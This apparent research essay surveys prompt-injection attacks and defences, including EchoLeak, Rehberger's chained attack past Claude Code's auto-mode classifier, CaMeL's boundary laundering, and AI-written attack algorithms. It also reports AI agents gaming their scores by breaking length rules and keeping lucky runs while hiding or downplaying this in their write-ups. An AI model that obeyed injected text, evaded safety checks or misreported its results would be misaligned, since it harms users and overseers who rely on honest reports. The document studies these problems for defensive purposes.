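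*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, an early case of prompt injection in a widely used product. The flaw came to light in mid-2025 and affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and files. If an attacker sent an employee an email with hidden text, Copilot would read it during background work and leak confidential data, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

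### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of any tools as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions the highest priority and outside text the lowest. But this ranking is only a learned tendency. The network processes all the tokens in the same calculation, and nothing in it prevents a sentence on a web page from having the same effect as a sentence typed by the user.

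Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. The agent needs the amount and the account number, so it can't ignore the email's text. If the email also says that the supplier has changed banks, the agent has to decide whether this is legitimate information or an attack. Human bookkeepers face the same problem and sometimes get it wrong.

Several safeguards against jailbreaks don't help much against prompt injection. Banning the account would punish the victim. A classifier trained to recognise weapons recipes won't detect a hijacked agent forwarding a file, which is harmful only if the user didn't want it forwarded. Gleave was optimistic about preventing jailbreaks because the model has to keep helping the attacker for thousands of words, but a hijacked agent can do its damage in a single action.

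Attackers have disadvantages too. They usually can't see how the agent responds or what task the user gave it, so they have to guess when writing their text. But they can test it on their own copy of the same product, and one page can reach every agent that visits it. Cross also reports that OpenAI's red team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, found injections that spread in simulated environments. These made agents pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injected text into their emails, files and chat posts, where other agents might read it.

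### Resistance of the models, 2025 to 2026

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models against the same attacks, using 949 test cases adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, agents handle email, banking, chat and travel, and some of the text they read contains injections. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Against two models from 2026, they succeeded in 1.5% of cases for Claude Fable 5 and in none for GPT-5.5.

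Low attack success rates on this benchmark don't always mean that a model is robust. Only 2.1% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the comparison, but it also completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been bad at carrying out the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, which may have lowered its rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and is little evidence of robustness to stronger, adaptive ones.

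People who adapt their attacks have so far broken every model in Gray Swan's large contests. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that participants in an earlier contest broke all 50 agents, with about one policy violation for every 25 chats. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government AI institutes, organised a harder contest in which attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. In that contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once, according to Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026).

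OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures for successive models. It tests them with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write injections. In the "direct" tests, a user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak. In the "indirect" tests, third-party content contains malicious instructions meant to make the agent go beyond what the user asked for. The table shows the share of attacks that worked, calculated from OpenAI's defence rates.

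| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

The figures for the first two models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those for the other two come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October release.

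Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks is one-eighteenth that of GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol's is only about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and Luna to everyone else. In this test, attacks on these default models succeeded 14 to 20 times as often as attacks on Astra, the company's best model.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6 and scaled up the approach for Astra, so the test partly measures how well the models resist an attacker they were trained against. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark is more independent. It consists of 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, and the score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. The score fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent, these scores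 would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. This is a three- to fourfold improvement, compared with 18-fold on OpenAI's own test.

*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports a score of 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, which is better than Astra's. The contestants wrote the benchmark's attacks before Astra came out, so attacks adapted to Astra would probably succeed more often.

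Another OpenAI test gives the same ranking. The company gave agents a browsing task in which they could come across a message board with instructions to, for example, reveal private information. Among the agents that found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time, and Astra never.

No single test covers the whole period. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them. VentureBeat found that four developers publish results on different benchmarks, which makes quick comparisons misleading. Harder scenarios can also produce far worse results than those above. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Simon Segal work for Alice, a company that sells AI security and so has an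 interest in alarming results, just as developers have an interest in reassuring ones.

Models have probably become much more resistant, since attack success rates fell on AgentDojo, GPT-Red's attacks and Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that developers had made their models substantially more robust since 2024. He also said that setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A shortage of good attackers would make measured success rates fall even if the models stayed the same.

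### Two tests of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on its user's computer. In its "auto mode", an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user to approve a command. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test how well this setup resisted indirect injections, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, according to the result quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security.

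Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested.

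In August 2026, Johann Rehberger attacked the same product. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) calls him one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today. His attack worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). It led the agent through a series of decisions that were each defensible and ended with the agent running the attacker's code, without ever telling the agent to do anything harmful. Rehberger says such an attack makes "the malicious path the one worth pursuing" for an agent trying to finish its task. Willison notes that in a few runs, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

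The small sample makes the exact rate uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Even three successes in five tries would happen less than 3% of the time if the true rate were below 15%. The tests are not directly comparable, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared list of attacks worked, while Rehberger measured how often one attack worked after he had designed it for this target. Nasr and colleagues found the same contrast when they attacked 12 published defences.

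Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". The company's position was that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, which can't be expected to catch a determined attacker who chains together harmless-looking steps. On this view, the real security boundary is isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections, because even a fooled agent can't leak passwords it can't access.

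### CaMeL

Isolation is a crude defense, because an email agent needs to both read private messages and send messages. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to control what happens between those two steps. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two language models, one that issues instructions and one that reads untrusted text.

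Suppose a user asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes to go to a colleague called Julie. The request goes through four stages:

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes and stores them. The planning model never sees what they say.
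3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools. If the notes contain an order to email the company's files to a stranger, the worst this model can do is write a bad summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks a set of rules, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

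Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of actions the agent could take. Outside text can influence which sequence happens, but it can't add a new action. For instance, if the program contains the line "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", the notes can affect whether the agent adds an entry. The guarantee holds however clever the injection is, because the model that chooses the actions never reads it. Unlike the certificates for image classifiers, this guarantee doesn't require a limit on the size of the attack.

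The data inside a permitted action can still be wrong. An attacker who controls the notes can make the summary false, and if the program looks up Julie's address in the notes, the attacker can supply a different address. The rules in the fourth stage are meant to stop the second attack, but they work only if someone has written the right ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite work by Garby, Gordon and Sands showing that the interpreter sometimes treats a value as trusted when it depends indirectly on untrusted text.

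CaMeL agents also complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a file turns out to be somewhere else, an ordinary agent can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for this. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the program continued as normal. Developers also have to document in advance exactly what each tool returns.

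### Agents that instruct other agents

Many newer systems have one agent that divides up the work and several others that carry out the parts. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of information about job applicants. A second agent fetched the information from a database, and a third was responsible for sending messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

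The first two agents behaved correctly because their planning models never received the database text. The coordinator's program then put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent handled the message as its user's request, so its planning model treated the planted instruction as trusted and added an email to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

They also proved that the weakness is general. If a system of this kind has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, and users can ask an agent to use one tool and pass the result to another, then some request will let untrusted text reach an agent as an instruction.

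Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model can read only the instructions. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the AgentDojo cases, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

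The extra protection lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. So far it covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from exactly one other agent. Agents that communicate as equals or write to a shared message board would need a different scheme.

### Whether the problem can be solved

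OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on computer security, warned the same month that prompt injection may never be completely preventable. The Centre compared it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name field of a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so the Centre advised organisations to design systems that limit the damage an attack can do.

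Both statements are about complete prevention, so they are consistent with the large improvements since then. GPT-Red's attacks succeed against Astra 0.21% of the time, a big drop from 3.77%, but that is still about one success in every 500 attacks. OpenAI's comparison with scams also suggests what a tolerable outcome might look like. People are still vulnerable to fraud, but banks keep losses bearable with payment limits, second signatures and calls to confirm unusual transfers.

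CaMeL restores the separation that databases have between instructions and data by enforcing it outside the model. Whether this solves the problem depends on the standard. The quarantined model is as easy to fool as before, so the model itself is no more robust. But FAR.AI's standard is only that attackers can't cause a catastrophe, and a system like this could meet it wherever the danger comes from actions the user never asked for. A company that only wants its files to stay private has little reason to care whether the protection comes from the model or from the system around it.

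The model's robustness matters more when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. If someone asks an agent to book the hotel with the best reviews, a hotel owner can plant text that makes the quarantined model praise that hotel. The agent then books it, as the program allows. Stricter rules don't help, because the task requires the agent to choose based on outside text. The only protection is a model that is hard to fool, or a person who checks the choice.

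The balance between the two approaches will therefore depend partly on what people want agents to do. CaMeL reduced performance less with stronger models, so better planning may allow secure designs to handle more kinds of work. But developers are also selling agents for increasingly broad tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI described "dots", its new always-on agents, as "built to handle everything", and nobody can write the whole plan for such an agent before it starts reading.

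## How AI-run research changes attack and defence

AI agents can now do part of a robustness researcher's job, such as writing attacks, running experiments and proving properties of software. This makes research easier for both attackers and defenders, so the effect on robustness depends on which side gains more. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes two possible outcomes. Advances in machine learning tend to improve both attacks and defences, so the natural expectation is that the balance stays the same. The systems of 2040 would then resist attacks from 2020 but fall to newer ones. However, defenders would gain if there is a technical solution that is hard to find but makes systems nearly impossible to exploit. More research would make finding it more likely, and once it was found, further research would help attackers little.

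### Attacks written by agents

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers without human help. They searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code. After discarding near-duplicates and code that wouldn't run, they had 51 working implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and its attack succeeded if changes to the images within the usual size limit cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

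Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only about one in eight of the published defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the published defences (11 of 51, or 21%) but fewer of the exercises (13). These results required an agent designed for the task, because general-purpose coding agents broke nothing. Attempting to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

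Most of the failures are weak evidence of how strong the defences were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get 20 of the 51 defences to run in the form an attack needs. No model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The 21% therefore measures programming skill as much as robustness. It also dates from March 2025. A 2026 paper still quoted it as the best result, but current models program much better and would probably break more.

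That paper, *Claudini* (2026), describes agents that improve the attack algorithms themselves. The researchers gave an agent 33 existing algorithms, their past results and a script that scores new algorithms under a fixed computing budget. In each of about 100 rounds, the agent proposed a variation, wrote the code, ran it and studied the score. The researchers then tested the best algorithms on cases the agent had never seen.

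The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers can use to filter harmful messages. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, practised on a single harmful request. Of 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing algorithm got 19 past the filter, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 30 and 32.

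In the second, harder experiment, the agents developed their algorithms on three small models and a practice task unrelated to prompt injection. The researchers then used these algorithms to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. For comparison, they gave each of the 25 best existing algorithms 100 rounds of automatic tuning. The best of these succeeded in 82% of 50 test cases, while algorithms by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, succeeded in all 50.

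The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. On the practice task, where a lower score is better, Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library of algorithms. When it started with a single algorithm and internet access, it reached only 2.12. For GPT-5.5, the scores were 1.06 and 6.03. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. *Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have limited the agents, and it calls the results a lower bound on what research agents can do.

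They don't consider the new algorithms a major advance in jailbreaking, because these attacks need access to the target's parameters. Open-weight models are still exposed, including open-weight filters that companies put in front of other models.

### Automated work on defences

Defenders can use the same tools for testing. *Claudini* proposes trusting a new defence only after it has survived attacks by research agents. Adaptive attacks, which used to need an expert with time to spare, would then become routine.

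Developers can also train models on automated attacks, as OpenAI already does with GPT-Red's injections. In the Go experiments, finding the attacks took far more compute than training against them, so agents that find attacks faster would reduce the main use of compute. Injections succeed less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models differ in other ways too, so training on injections may explain only part of the improvement.

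It is harder to let an agent invent defences than attacks, because the score for a defence is less trustworthy. Anyone can confirm that an attack works by running the model and checking that its answer changes. High robust accuracy, however, may mean either that the defence is good or that the attack used to test it is weak. An agent told to maximise robust accuracy could therefore score well by masking gradients, which human researchers did for years without noticing.

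Agents exploit such openings. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then began making its attack strings longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. This gaming was exposed because its practice score improved dramatically while its results on new cases did not. Exposing similar gaming in a defence requires a better attack than the one the agent optimised against, and it is possible that nobody has one yet.

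Proofs avoid this problem, because a simple program can check every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. For comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system.

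These proofs don't yet extend to the behaviour of neural networks, for three reasons. First, software has exact properties to prove, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own", while general-purpose models still lack them. Second, ordinary code consists of functions with separate purposes, so a prover can handle them one at a time, but a network's parameters aren't divided this way. Third, a proof can only confirm what is already true. Claude can correct the faulty lines in a buggy library and then prove the result, but a network that misclassifies an attacked picture has no faulty line to correct, so someone has to train a better network first.

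AI-written proofs could still help with the software around a model. For example, CaMeL's interpreter sometimes treats untrusted data as trusted. Because the interpreter is an ordinary program, a proof could show that a corrected version never does this.

### Whether agents can invent a training method

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that further progress on image classifiers needs better algorithms. The most relevant test of whether AI could supply them is to ask agents for a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for the last stage of a language model's training and asked them to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch judged their methods against one from a human-written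 2026 paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for this and excluding gains made outside the rules. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

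Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. This may be a bigger obstacle to robustness research than the lack of ideas. Much of the field's trouble has come from defences that looked better than they were, and agents that work this way would produce more of them more quickly.

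The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Implementing a known idea was therefore also difficult.

The 15% comes from one task and one measure, so it could easily have been higher or lower with another paper. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the contrast with *Claudini* fits a wider pattern. According to the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many evaluations have found that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, while real research involves much more.

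This pattern currently favours attackers. Recombining known tools was enough to outperform every existing attack algorithm, but a general defence probably needs a new idea. If agents become able to produce new ideas, defenders have more to gain, because attackers are already doing well without them.

### Why ciphers eventually held

FAR.AI's essay uses cryptography as its example of a field where defenders eventually won. People have used ciphers for thousands of years, and for most of that time others broke them. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany both read many of each other's messages. The 1975 Data Encryption Standard was also broken, but its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), remains secure. According to the essay, the two sides were evenly matched for decades until better mathematics gave defenders the advantage.

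Two things made this possible. The first was a precise definition of security. In a standard version, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them and has to guess which it was. The cipher is secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power satisfies

$$P(\text{correct guess}) \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. The definition doesn't list attacks, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of. It also allows the attacker to know everything about the cipher except the key.

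Ciphers also let defenders add security with little extra work. Trying every key of $k$ bits takes up to $2^k$ attempts, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the user's. The 1975 standard had 56-bit keys, while AES keys have at least 128 bits, which allows at least $2^{72}$ (almost five billion trillion) times as many keys.

Robustness generally lacks two advantages that cryptography has: a precise definition of security, and a way to make attacks much harder with little extra compute. The precise definitions of robustness cover only a small part of what attackers can do, and there is no agreed test of what counts as harmful output from a language model. Howe and colleagues found that doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubles the compute an attacker needs, whereas adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of a brute-force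 attack.

A further difference is that a cipher can shut out everyone who lacks the key, while a chatbot has to be useful to strangers, some of whom are attackers. Some defences for language models do rely on a secret, but Nasr and colleagues tested two of these and both failed.

The analogy fits better where someone has recreated these conditions. CaMeL's guarantee, for instance, covers injections that nobody has written yet. In its essay, FAR.AI also expects that even in poker, researchers could build a program whose losses to any opponent are limited. In both cases, the designers know exactly what they want to prevent.

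### HAWK

In July 2026, AI produced evidence against a simple reading of this history. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that was designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic, and HAWK was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future standard. Finding the weakness took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026).

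*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. For example, a version meant to require $2^{128}$ steps to break would require about $2^{64}$, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers could restore the original level by doubling the key size, but HAWK's only advantage over the alternatives was its efficiency. The attack has recovered keys only from a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge.

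Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools that experts could have combined themselves. The agents in *Claudini* made progress in the same way. Good attacks can evidently go undiscovered for years because few people have time to try all the combinations of known tools, and agents are well suited to that work.

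So a defence's record of survival depends on who has attacked it. HAWK had survived years of expert review. Most defences for neural networks have had far less scrutiny, and adversarial training, which has the longest record among them, earned that record against human attackers.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect the US government's new quantum-resistant standards. They haven't published the methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

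Earlier that week, Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers think the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The standards' large safety margins protected them from this attack, and no neural network has comparable margins.

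The official response also suggests that defenders may not need a cipher that lasts forever if they can change ciphers faster than attackers can exploit a flaw. In an advisory, the US National Security Agency urged the owners of sensitive systems to replace vulnerable ciphers quickly and to make future replacements easy. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the advisory as stressing that "replaceability matters as much as strength". Companies that run their own models can do something similar, as Anthropic did when it retrained a classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks.

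### What would tip the balance

The most important factor is whether defences become easy to check. If a quick and reliable test existed, a developer could have agents propose many defences and keep one that passed, even if the agents were unreliable and overstated their results. Proofs provide such a test for software. For neural networks, the best available test is to have strong agents attack the defence, but next year's agents may still break a defence that survives.

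Timing usually favours attackers, because a developer has to settle on a defence before release and attackers can use every later improvement in AI against it. If automation halved the price of an attack every six months, a jailbreak that cost $14,000 at release would cost $3,500 a year later. A company can respond by updating its safeguards, but it can't update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Encrypted messages have the same weakness, and according to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting them to decrypt later.

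Secrecy can give defenders a head start, because the leading companies can look for flaws with stronger models than most attackers have. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun strengthening safeguards against using their models to attack widely used ciphers. Those safeguards work only if they resist jailbreaks, so the security of some ciphers may now depend partly on the robustness of language models.

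Secrecy about attack methods might slow down other people's agents too, because the *Claudini* agents relied heavily on a library of published attacks. But it would also slow outside researchers who test defences. *Claudini* justifies releasing its code by arguing that attackers would find the weaknesses anyway. Kimi K2.6 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the main test, which supports this argument because it means that no single company controls the ability to find such attacks.

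FAR.AI expects that once much of the economy runs on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness could match today's spending on all information security, or even a country's defence budget. Attackers would also have more to gain. Defenders can spread the cost of a fix over all their users, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw, so defenders have to find them all.

How much this spending achieves depends on whether the flaws run out. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws, and automated testing has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance of fixing all 20 is then $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. If better agents raise the probability per flaw to 99%, the chance of fixing them all rises to 82%, so cheaper research helps the defender a great deal. But if every fix leaves room for a new variation of the attack, as happened with the ring attacks in Go, cheaper research mostly helps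 attackers find more variations. For language models, the evidence is mixed. Experts now need much longer to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended systems, which suggests that flaws are getting scarcer, but the UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested.

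## How the timing of transformative AI changes the forecast

Automated research can protect the first transformative AI systems only if it produces a solution before they arrive. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI gave probabilities for when that solution will come. It set a low standard for a solution, which is that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

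| Outcome | FAR.AI's probability, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| A solution before transformative AI | 20% |
| A solution after transformative AI | 45% |
| No solution ever | 35% |

These estimates are FAR.AI's subjective judgements and are not based on a model or survey. They imply a 65% chance that the problem is eventually solved. If transformative AI arrives before a solution, the chance of a later solution is 45/80, or 56%. FAR.AI therefore thought a solution was more likely than not, but expected it to come too late for the first transformative systems.

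### The arguments for each outcome

A solution could come early, either from a new algorithm or from steady progress alongside AI's other abilities. FAR.AI thought that researchers had probably tried the easy ideas already, but that insights are too hard to predict to rule out a new algorithm. Steady progress was also possible because more capable models are often somewhat more robust, though capability doesn't guarantee robustness.

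The 45% estimate for a late solution reflects both the limited progress made in a decade of work and the much greater effort expected once the economy depends on AI and AI systems do part of the research.

The argument that the problem will never be solved is that attackers may gain as much from better machine learning as defenders do. FAR.AI thought it might be enough for a system to notice when someone is exploiting it and learn to resist while it runs. But a system that learns from its attackers also lets them influence its training data.

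Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has since become more hopeful. Discussing the essay with readers in 2023, he wrote that he largely considered robustness intractable and was more excited about safety methods that don't need it. In October 2024, he still called jailbreaks "far from a solved problem". By 2026, he thought defenders had the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he estimated existential risk from AI at about 10% over the next few decades, and that careful engineering could probably reduce it to about 1% without a research breakthrough.

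None of these statements includes new probabilities for the three outcomes. Two changes since 2023 affect the 20% in opposite directions. The best safeguards have improved a lot, which makes an early solution more likely, but many forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner, which leaves less time to find one.

### What the arrival date tells us

A later date for transformative AI gives researchers more time, and it is also evidence about how transformative AI will work. If it turns out to be 30 years away, scaling up today's methods must have fallen short, and whatever replaced them might not have the same weaknesses.

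FAR.AI describes a version of this view in which current systems offer only "a facsimile of intelligence". KataGo, for example, is known to struggle with Go positions that require careful counting. On this view, it is more surprising that such a program beats people than that it has weaknesses, and systems that really understood what they were doing would not have most of these weaknesses, even if nobody worked on robustness. FAR.AI found this plausible but was very uncertain about it, and expected it to convince mainly people who already thought transformative AI was far off.

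If transformative AI arrives in a year or two, it will almost certainly be a neural network trained and safeguarded much like today's. Robustness would then have to come from methods that already exist or are close to working. FAR.AI thought that, on short timelines, the problem was unlikely to be solved within a decade, because the previous decade had achieved so little. Since then, progress on image classifiers has been slow, but the best-defended chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak on biology questions.

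New methods wouldn't necessarily be more robust, either. When researchers built a Go program on a different kind of network, it lost to the same attack that had beaten KataGo. A long wait still makes robustness by default more likely, but how much more is a guess.

### Vulnerability as a sign that transformative AI is far off

People have also used adversarial examples to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Most adversarial examples look like incompetence, because the system misunderstands something basic. FAR.AI agreed in 2023 that this was, all else being equal, a reason to expect transformative AI later. But it added that people had known about adversarial examples for about ten years, so their forecasts should mostly have taken them into account.

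Skilled testers can still jailbreak models that do well at work requiring a lot of understanding. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems himself, said such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". The view that such failures show a lack of real understanding wrongly predicts that vulnerable systems will do badly at this kind of work.

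Neural networks can evidently do research mathematics even though odd prompts and hidden instructions can fool them. Adversarial examples are therefore much weaker evidence that transformative AI is far off than they seemed to be in 2023.

Adversarial attacks could still delay transformative AI by making companies reluctant to use it. Customers, suppliers and competitors sometimes try to trick the systems they deal with, a problem AI doesn't face when it works on mathematics. If companies won't let agents handle payments because an email can hijack them, AI will change the economy more slowly, however capable it is. The delay would give researchers more time to find a solution and companies more reason to pay for one.

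### A fixed chance per year

A simple model shows how much the date can matter. Suppose researchers have the same chance $p$ of finding a solution every year. The chance that they find one within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{T} .$$

If $p$ is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, this is 2% after one year, 10% after five and 45% after 30. If research runs at $s$ times its normal speed, $T$ becomes $sT$, so one year at ten times the normal speed counts as ten years and gives 18%.

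FAR.AI didn't use this model, but the 2% rate happens to reach its 20% after about 11 years, or around 2034 if you count from the essay. Other rates give very different results:

| Yearly chance | 1 year | 5 years | 30 years | 1 year at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 3% | 19% | 7% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 45% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 79% | 40% |

The lowest rate comes from mathematics. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half remained unsolved after 100 years. The pattern was close to a constant 0.7% chance of being solved each year. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort this figure. One likely bias is that conjectures that take longer to solve have more time to become famous. Robustness also differs from a conjecture because a partial solution may be good enough.

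Researchers have worked on adversarial robustness for about 13 years without solving it. If the yearly chance of a solution were 2%, they would still have no solution after 13 years 77% of the time. That figure falls to 51% if the yearly chance were 5%, and to 5.5% if it were 20%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high yearly chance, but we can't tell from it whether 2% or 5% is closer.

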